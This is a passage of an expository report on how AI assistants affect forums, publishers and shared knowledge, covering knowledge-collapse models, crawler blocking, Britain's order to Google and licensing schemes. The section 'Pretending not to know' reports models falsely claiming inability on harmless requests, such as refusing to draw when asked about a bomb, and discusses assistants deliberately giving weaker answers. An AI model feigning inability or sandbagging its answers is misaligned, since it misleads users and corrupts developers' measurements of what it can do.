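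An AI agent that gives the investor good personal advice leaves her with less reason to study. She makes a better decision today but adds less to shared knowledge, and nobody charges her for that loss. The MIT Stone Center paper gives the example of an engineer who diagnoses a rare bug mainly to fix her own system. Writing up the diagnosis on Stack Overflow would mostly help other people.

In this model, welfare can rise at first as AI advice becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls. The severity of the fall depends on how sharply people cut their effort to learn when the reward for it drops. If a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of general knowledge without destroying it. If effort is more sensitive than that, AI above a certain accuracy eventually destroys all general knowledge. The personal advice is then worthless too, because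 people can't use it without general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making AI advice less precise, or "garbling" it, could prevent this. The MIT Stone Center describes the two phases of the policy that maximises long-run welfare as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to let knowledge recover, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

A cap on accuracy would bind every company, so none could profit by ignoring it. But a regulator would have to know the best level of accuracy, which a theoretical model can't supply, and would have to make advice worse even for people whose own efforts would have added nothing to public knowledge. The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, knowledge no longer falls to zero, although AI still reduces human learning as long as AI can't fully replace that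 learning.

The same model supports improving how people pool what they learn, a policy with much smaller drawbacks. Better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, because each person's effort then helps more people. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, agrees that this holds however sensitive effort is. A government could therefore support public forums and repositories without first working out how inaccurate AI ought to be.

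### Pretending not to know

Taitler and Ben-Porat group refusals, deliberately poor answers and false claims of ignorance together because all of them send people to the forum. But they affect the person asking very differently. If an assistant says, "I'd rather you asked this on the forum," she knows that it is withholding something and can go elsewhere, whereas she may act on a deliberately weak answer.

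Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It shouldn't deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it can do no better. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it has to be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector".

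Models have feigned inability without any such policy. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, Claude 3 Sonnet said that it could draw a cat using text characters, but when asked about a bomb, it said that it couldn't draw at all. About three-quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects tested produced this switch, and none produced the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku listed software projects about "delicious fish" but said that it couldn't search for projects about "rotten fish". These are old models, and Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often the behaviour occurs.

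Anthropic worries about such behaviour partly because developers need accurate measurements of what their models can do. Training an assistant to feign ignorance about new software would encourage the same habit. It would also make the assistant's true admissions of ignorance less useful. If an assistant doesn't know the answers to 10 questions in every 100 and pretends not to know the answers to another 10, half of its admissions are false, and users can't tell which ones.

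In the first three rounds of the example, the forum is the better choice, and an assistant using selective response can easily be honest about why it sends users there: "I've seen very little about this release. The project's forum is more likely to know." That is good advice, and an assistant should give it even if its company gains nothing. By round four, an honest assistant would have to say something like, "I can probably answer this, but I'd like you to ask on the forum so that other people can use the reply." Many users would respond by opening a competitor's app, so honesty makes it even harder for a company to keep withholding answers its assistant could probably give.

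### The person asking and the people who ask later

An open refusal is honest, but it leaves the programmer without her answer. In the example, the fourth silent round lowers the average value to users from about 0.57 to 0.50 in that round, but raises it by about 0.05 in each of the six later rounds. The total gain is nearly five times the loss, so someone who cares only about total value to users would hold back the answer.

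Whether that is fair depends on who the later users are. If the same programmers ask about the software in every round, each of them gives up a little now and gets more back later. But a programmer who needs help only once would give up some of it so that other people could get better answers. She wouldn't have agreed to this, and neither she nor the company could check whether those people benefited.

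Developers have mostly promised to serve the person asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. A company that withheld good answers to win a larger market share later would break that commitment, even if it did so openly. Withholding them to benefit future users is harder to judge, because "users" could mean the person in the conversation or everyone who will ever use the product.

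The harm a refusal does also depends on the question. Someone choosing between two programming libraries can wait a day for replies, but a parent asking about a child's fever can't. Even for programming questions, a company could ask users to volunteer public posts instead of refusing to answer. An assistant could answer a programmer's question, then offer to draft a post with the error message and the solution. She could test the solution and publish the post if it worked. This would probably produce fewer threads than refusing, but nobody would be denied an answer, and a user who had tested the solution could say whether it was right.

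### Whether sources are owed an audience

Some people would object to holding back answers on the grounds that sources have no right to readers. A newspaper owns neither the facts it reports nor its readers' attention. A reader who learns about a council vote from a neighbour does the newspaper no wrong, and nobody thinks the neighbour should have kept quiet to protect its sales. Many forum volunteers wrote their answers to help strangers, so an assistant that passes those answers on could be doing what they wanted.

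This argument is convincing against the claim that a source should keep its audience simply because it had one before. If a website's only product is a number that people can now get faster elsewhere, its losses don't oblige its former visitors to return.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* is less forgiving of AI companies. It argues that the major models couldn't exist without freely available public material, and that fairness is a separate question from copyright: "That which is legal may still be unjust." Unlike the neighbour, who repeats one story to one person, an AI company builds a business on millions of people's work and needs them to keep producing more. It is reasonable to think that the company owes them something, but it doesn't follow that it owes them visits. If it owes forum volunteers credit, money or support, it can provide these itself, whereas refusing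 to answer shifts the burden to its users, who have to spend time looking elsewhere.

The case for selective response doesn't depend on this dispute. Taitler and Ben-Porat's model includes only the company's revenue and the value users receive, not any interests of the forum. Even if sources are owed nothing, future users may need someone to write about next year's software. That is a reason to care whether forums survive, but only where people would lose information that an assistant couldn't get another way.

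### Sending unanswered questions to a forum

An assistant could also bring questions to a forum without withholding answers from users. Fono and colleagues propose that AI companies send forums the questions their models can't answer, and that each forum decide which ones to publish. The forum gets challenging questions and readers, and the company gets expert answers to learn from. No money changes hands. Payments could put off volunteers, and Fono and colleagues worry that a forum that depended on them would gradually adopt the AI company's priorities.

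The company and the forum would have to cooperate without telling each other everything. The company might not want to reveal its full list of failures, since competitors could learn where its assistant is weak. The forum might want to limit machine-submitted questions so that it still feels like a community, and could reject a whole batch that seemed to serve only the company.

Fono and colleagues simulated the arrangement with about 396,000 questions that people posted on five Stack Exchange communities between July 2024 and July 2025. Each week, a simulated AI company picked up to 100 questions from a pool, and a simulated forum published up to 50 of them. The company valued questions whose text its model predicted poorly, a sign that the model had something to learn, while the forum valued questions that would attract many views.

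These aims hardly overlapped. The average correlation between how unpredictable a question was and how many views it received was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Questions about new AI tools often scored high on both measures, but a common installation problem could attract many readers and teach the model nothing.

The researchers compared three ways for the company to choose questions. They measured each side's benefit against a generous estimate of what it could have gained if both sides had shared all their information and chosen the questions together. The ranges cover three small open models.

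| How the company chooses | Company's share of the ideal benefit | Forum's share of the ideal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| The questions its model finds hardest | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Hard questions that the forum is likely to accept | 51–63% | 58–70% |

The forum rejected many questions from a company that sent only those it most wanted answered, so that company did worse than one that learned the forum's preferences. Considering the forum's interests therefore benefited the company, even without payment or shared secrets.

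The simulation leaves out the most important step, in which people answer the submitted questions and a model learns from the replies. It also used questions that people had already chosen to post, which may be clearer than the failed conversations a company would have to draw on. Unpredictable text isn't always informative. The model may have struggled with one high-scoring question, titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble", because it was badly worded. A company would also need its users' permission to publish questions from private chats, and would have to remove anything that identified them or their employers.

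Fifty extra questions a week would come to about 217 a month. That is more than a fifth of what Stack Overflow received in September 2026, but about 0.2% of what it received in the month ChatGPT was released.

Fono and colleagues simulated only one company and one forum. With several companies, the free-rider problem would return in a milder form. Competitors could still learn from the published answers, but the company that submitted the questions would lose no users by doing so. Its main burdens would be choosing and cleaning the questions and revealing some of its assistant's failures.

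## Letting sources refuse use or charge for it

A newspaper that has no copyright claim over an AI answer can still try to keep AI companies away from its articles or charge them for access. Either approach works only if the newspaper can recognise AI crawlers and would lose no more readers by refusing them than it loses to AI answers.

### What a site can block

If a newspaper blocks an AI company's training crawler, this affects only models that the company has yet to train, so the answers from its current models don't change. Blocking the company's search crawler keeps the newspaper's articles out of those answers, but it also removes the links to the newspaper.

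Google uses one crawler for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. Until 2026, the closest thing to an opt-out was the nosnippet tag. As Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains, the tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the ordinary snippet under its link.

| Control | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | A request to a named crawler to stay away | Crawlers that ignore the file or use another name |
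| Server block | The site refuses requests from a known crawler | Crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers |
| Login or paywall | Only readers who have signed in can see the text | Copies and rewrites on other sites |
| Google-Extended | Keeps pages out of training for Google's Gemini models and out of answers in the Gemini app | Links and text in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Google's search AI control, new in 2026 | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training |

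Many crawlers comply with robots.txt, but violations seem to have become more common. TollBit, a licensing platform, reported that about 3% of AI bots' requests to the sites it monitors violated robots.txt at the end of 2024, and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Some of these requests may have come from tools that open a page because a user asked for it, which AI companies often treat as exempt. TollBit also has a financial interest in the issue, because it earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough.

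A server block is stronger, but it works only if the site recognises the crawler. In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser on sites that had blocked it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

Cloudflare has also compared how many pages companies crawl with how many visitors they send to sites. In June 2025, it counted about 14 page requests from Google for every visit Google sent, about 1,700 for OpenAI and about 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios are old for such a fast-changing business, and they overstate the imbalance because visits from some mobile apps don't show where the reader came from. They also combine crawling for training with crawling for search, and a training crawl may send no visitors whether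 or not the model later replaces any visits. The ratios show how little traffic publishers get in exchange for access, but they don't measure how much traffic AI answers take away.

Newer standards cover what a company may do with a page after fetching it. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced "content signals", which let a site allow or refuse search, AI answers and training separately. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which published the robots.txt standard, set up a group that year to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Another standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets a site set a price for use. A crawler can ignore any of these as easily as robots.txt. They could still matter in European courts, because under Szpunar's reading of EU law a machine-readable refusal takes away a developer's right to use the text for training without permission.

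### Charging for each crawl

Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, the site's server can answer with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. A site can charge some crawlers, admit others for free and block the rest.

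Charging per crawl avoids the cost of negotiating a contract, so a small site can do it as easily as a large one. But the number of crawls is a poor measure of how much an AI company uses an article. If five companies each crawled a newspaper's article 20 times at one cent a crawl, the newspaper would earn a dollar. Any of the companies could then keep a copy and answer thousands of questions from it. A licence could forbid this or charge for each answer, as Really Simple Licensing allows, but the newspaper would have to trust the company's count.

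Publishers can't charge Google this way without risking their place in ordinary search, so a separate control over AI features matters most for Google.

### The British order to Google

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how the company behaves. On 3 June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers stop it from using pages collected by its search crawler in its generative AI.

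Google must not lower an excluded site's ranking or display it less favourably in ordinary results. It also must not get around the refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, or retaliate by lowering the site's ranking in other countries. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), a companion rule from 17 June, requires objective and non-discriminatory ranking, including inside AI features.

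The order covers publishers anywhere, but only for answers shown to users in Britain. The CMA reasoned that if only British publishers could withdraw, their readers might go to foreign rivals.

The CMA extended its original proposal to cover fine-tuning after publishers warned that Google could otherwise train on articles it was no longer allowed to retrieve. Google doesn't have to remove anything a model has already learned, so opting out today mainly protects a publisher's future work. Google may also still use opted-out articles that appear in open-source datasets. Many publishers objected to this exception because they consider some of these datasets unlawful. The CMA replied that the datasets are open to everyone and that its order concerns what Google collects through search.

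Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. An earlier draft referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA dropped the phrase, partly because it is technically hard to tell which sources contributed significantly.

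Most of the order took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026. Google has nine months, until March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages. This could help a newspaper that publishes both exclusive investigations and routine listings, since it could withhold only the investigations.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see what Google was collecting for each purpose and block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA agreed that separate crawlers could work about as well as better controls, but thought they would cost more. A second crawler covering the whole web would add a little to each site's server load, and the total across billions of pages could be large. The CMA also pointed out that separate crawlers wouldn't stop Google from passing pages between its own systems, so somebody would still have to inspect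 those systems.

The CMA also put off any decision on payment. It expects the opt-out to improve publishers' bargaining position and will watch whether they sign more deals with Google. If publishers don't get a fair exchange, it may bring forward further measures.

### What Google has done since

Google announced its new control on the day of the order and began testing it with some British sites. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews then had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the control reached all websites worldwide on 31 August. The order required it only for answers shown in Britain.

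The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that every site is included unless its owner opts out, and that a change usually takes effect within a few days. An owner can also exclude one section of a site, so a newspaper could keep its investigations in a separate directory and exclude only that, without waiting for page-level controls.

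Publishers choose separately whether to allow training, through Google-Extended. A newspaper that refuses training can still appear in AI Overviews but not in answers from the Gemini app, because Google-Extended covers both training and the app's answers. Google told the CMA that splitting the two would let publishers free-ride by accepting traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. Publishers could make a similar objection to a company that uses their articles and sends them few readers.

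Google's new click reports group searches by topic instead of listing them, which Google says protects users' privacy (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The reports let a publisher estimate how many visits it would lose by leaving AI features, but not how many it would get back.

### The European Union's antitrust case

The European Commission opened an antitrust case into Google in December 2025. According to DW, it is examining whether Google pays publishers too little for their content or sets unfair conditions for keeping it out of AI summaries, and whether Google's terms put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

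The European Publishers Council filed a formal complaint in February 2026, which PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026) expected to add momentum to the case. The Commission then asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out was useful to them, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026) suggests that their answers may determine whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient.

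Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026. In August, a press trade association asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for the summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). By the end of October, five French publisher groups had sent the European Commission evidence from the launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue in the case. It has no legal deadline for a decision (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*), so publishers could wait years.

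### Why refusing alone may not help

When a newspaper opts out of Google's AI Overviews, the Overview usually still appears. Google tells site owners that content from other sites will still be available and "may appear similar to yours". Agarwal and Sen argue that opting out may therefore not solve the main problem, because the answer reduces visits no matter which site supplied it.

Their April figures allow a rough calculation. Per 1,000 searches, other websites get about 380 clicks with an Overview, perhaps 30 of them from its own links, and about 610 without one. Suppose a newspaper gets a tenth of each kind of click:

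| Situation | Visits to the newspaper per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| It stays in the Overview | 38 |
| It leaves, and Google writes the Overview from other sites | 35 |
| Every site with the information leaves, and Google shows no Overview | 61 |

The newspaper loses three visits if it is the only site to leave the Overview, but every site would gain if they all left together. If one site stayed, however, it would be the only one in the Overview. The Overview might also remain even if every site left, because Google might be able to answer from what its model learned in training. Exclusive facts strengthen a newspaper's refusal, but only until another site rewrites them.

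A site that leaves could also lose more than the three visits. Search Engine Journal reports figures from NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, on Google's Top Stories box of news links. The box appeared inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of the trending American searches where Google showed it. NewzDash's founder thinks that a site excluded from AI features will probably disappear from those boxes too. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample sizes. Agarwal and Sen raise the risk of a slower loss, because appearing in Overviews might over time help a site's ordinary ranking. The British order forbids Google from using the opt-out itself as a ranking signal, but it can't guarantee that a site readers see less often will stay as popular.

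Opting out may also cost some publishers money. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, cites a New York Post report that Google threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If Google is paying for articles to use in AI Overviews, that condition is an ordinary term of sale. If it is paying for something else, the condition makes refusal more expensive and weakens the bargaining power that the British regulator hoped to create.

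### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Many large publishers blocked AI crawlers before Google offered an opt-out. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studied 30 large American newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked at least one AI crawler, mostly in the second half of 2023. The paper compared traffic at sites after they blocked crawlers with traffic at sites that hadn't yet blocked them or never did. Total visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

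| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore | −6% | −14% to +2% |

The Comscore figures are the most relevant because they measure browsing by real households and so exclude automated visits. They are also the least certain, and they are consistent with blocking having had no effect on human readers.

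Zhao and Berman's checks found that traffic at the sites that blocked had followed the same trend as at the others before the blocking, and that 19 of the 24 made no other change to their robots.txt files at the time. When they assigned random blocking dates to the same publishers, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall in traffic as the real dates.

Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers lost traffic after blocking crawlers because chatbots mentioned them less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But the most commonly blocked crawlers were OpenAI's, and blocking a training crawler can't change a model that OpenAI has already trained. Few people reached news sites through chatbots in 2023, so a 7% loss within six weeks seems very large. The newspapers that blocked crawlers may have had something else in common that the checks missed.

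The effect also seems limited to the biggest sites. It was weaker for sites ranked 51st to 100th and absent for those ranked 101st to 500th, and after about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The data end before AI Overviews launched in May 2024, so they are weak evidence about Google's opt-out, but they give publishers good reason to doubt that blocking AI crawlers will bring their readers back.

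### Licences and shares of revenue

If refusing brings back few readers, it may be useful mainly as a threat in negotiations over payment. The table lists some of the best-known arrangements. Most of the sums come from press reports, and the parties may have changed the terms since.

| Arrangement | Reported terms | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credit for OpenAI's products | Flat licence |
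| Reddit and Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Flat licence |
| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | Flat licence |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus (2025) | 80% of a $5 monthly subscription, with an initial pool of $42.5 million | Share of revenue |
| ProRata's Gist search engine | Half of revenue | Each source's contribution to answers |

A flat licence gives the publisher a predictable income, and the AI company doesn't have to count how often it uses each article. But the price stays the same even if the company uses the articles twice as much. Under a revenue share, publishers earn more if the product succeeds and very little if it fails. Perplexity can offer 80% of its subscription fee partly because the subscription is a small part of its business.

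Even the large licences bring in little compared with the publishers' other income. News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, and the company's revenue was about $10 billion in the year it signed. Amazon's payments to The New York Times are roughly 1% of the Times's revenue. These publishers spend little to earn the money, but it couldn't make up for a large loss of readers.

Agarwal and Sen point out that a licence payment can offset lost advertising but doesn't bring the publisher new subscribers or information about what its readers want. Paying for each citation has the same weakness. They also warn that publishers could come to depend on Google for income as well as readers, and suggest this may be why sites such as Reddit have hesitated to renew their deals with the company.

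Small publishers mostly get nothing from licensing. An AI company gains little from one local newspaper, and a licence worth $2,000 a year might not cover the legal fees for drafting it. Agarwal and Sen expect individual deals to concentrate both money and visibility among publishers that are already powerful. Forum volunteers also go unpaid, since Google's $60 million goes to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts. Small sites could do better by licensing as a group, as songwriters do through royalty societies. The organisers of Really Simple Licensing set up a body to do this, but it can collect money only from AI companies that agree to pay or that a court orders to pay.

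Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, who study competition policy, argued to the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and that the regulator should require licensing instead. They pointed to the EU's press publishers' right, which let publishers refuse use or charge for it but left them too weak to get good terms from Google. Under mandatory licensing, neither side could threaten to walk away, but a regulator would have to set the price. Estimates of what news is worth to Google vary widely, which suggests that this would be hard.

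### Dividing the revenue from one answer

Paying sources by how much they contribute requires a rule for dividing the money. Suppose the woman who inherited her mother's house asks an assistant how to avoid the new tax. The answer includes two facts. The Gazette and the Herald both reported that heirs pay nothing extra for the first year if they file a form by March, and someone posted on a housing forum that the tax office rejects forms sent without a death certificate. The AI company sets aside 12 cents for the three sources, with 6 cents for each fact.

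An equal split gives each source 4 cents, so the two newspapers together get 8 cents for one fact and the forum gets 4 cents for the other.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to pay each source according to what it adds. If the assistant receives the sources one at a time, each source gets credit for any fact the assistant didn't already have. Its payment is its average credit over every possible order of the sources.

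| Order of arrival | Gazette | Herald | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette, Herald, forum | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gazette, forum, Herald | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Herald, Gazette, forum | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Herald, forum, Gazette | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Forum, Gazette, Herald | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Forum, Herald, Gazette | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average, in cents** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

The newspapers now share the 6 cents for their fact, and the forum keeps all 6 cents for its own fact. A simpler rule would remove each source in turn and pay it according to how much worse the answer became. Under that rule, neither newspaper would get anything, because the other could still supply the deadline.

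The result also depends on how the AI company values partial answers. Suppose the woman needs both facts, so an answer with only one is worth nothing. The Shapley value then gives the forum 8 cents and each newspaper 2 cents, because a useful answer requires the forum but only one of the newspapers.

This method protects the forum much better than it protects original reporting. If the Herald had copied the deadline from the Gazette, it would still get 3 cents. If ten more websites rewrote the story, the 12 sites with the deadline would get half a cent each. The ten rewriters would get 5 cents in total, while the Gazette, whose reporter called the tax assessor, would get half a cent. An equal split among all 13 sources would give the rewriters even more, about 9 cents. To reward the Gazette properly, the company would have to work out who reported the fact first and treat the copies as one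 source.

Calculating Shapley values for real answers is also difficult. With three sources there are eight combinations to value, but with 20 there are more than a million. A company can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but it still has to decide how much each partial answer is worth. Unless an outside auditor could check that judgement, publishers would have to trust the company that owes them money. The British regulator gave up on defining a "significant contribution" for deciding which links to show, so it would probably find it even harder to base payments on contribution.

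### Whether payment funds new reporting

A licence for an archive pays for articles that already exist. The publisher may spend the money on reporters, but it could also repay debt or pay shareholders. A licence that includes future articles gives the publisher more reason to keep reporting, since an AI company is less likely to renew a deal with a newspaper that has little new to offer. But if the fee is flat, the publisher receives the same amount whether or not it sends a reporter to the next council meeting.

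Payment for each use rewards new work more directly, but it favours subjects that many people ask about. Suppose the Gazette earned 3 cents from each answer based on its three-month investigation into unpaid tax bills. If 2,000 people in the town asked about it, the Gazette would earn $60. If the investigation cost $15,000, half a million people would have to ask to cover that cost. An article about a celebrity might reach that number in a day. Local reporting is expensive per reader, so paying by use would fund it badly even if the AI company counted every use correctly.

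Little evidence yet shows how publishers spend licence money. Zhao and Berman found that the share of publishers' job advertisements for editorial and content roles rose after ChatGPT's release. They also found that news sites added many more interactive features than retail sites did, which may help them offer something an assistant can't easily restate. But neither result concerns licensing, and job advertisements don't show how many reporters a newspaper dismissed.

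An AI company that needs reliable facts about local government could fund the reporting, for example by paying a reporter to cover several councils and publish the results openly. That would address the shortage of new facts more directly than buying an archive. But its competitors could use the reports without paying, as with forum threads. A shared fund would spread the cost, and Google's annual payment to Canadian news organisations shows that such a fund can exist when a law requires it.

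### Smaller AI developers

Large flat-fee licences favour large AI companies. A licence that costs $20 million a year comes to 20 cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but $200 per user for one with 100,000. If major publishers sell only this way, a small company has to build its assistant without their content. Charging by the crawl or by the answer is easier on small companies because they pay in proportion to what they use.

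Google gets pages free through its search crawler, while a new company has to persuade each publisher separately. No licence price removes that advantage, but the CMA expects its order to reduce it. Google argued that the rules could leave it under heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. The rules themselves do restrict Google more, but publishers could already block OpenAI or a startup without losing their place in Google's results, and the order mainly gives them the same choice over Google.

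If many publishers used that choice to refuse everyone who doesn't pay, universities and nonprofit developers would suffer more than Google, which can afford licences and already holds a huge index. Publishers could avoid some of this harm by offering free or cheap access for research and charging commercial assistants. A price list could set these different terms if crawlers identified themselves honestly, but content signals can't, because they describe only how a page is used, not who uses it.
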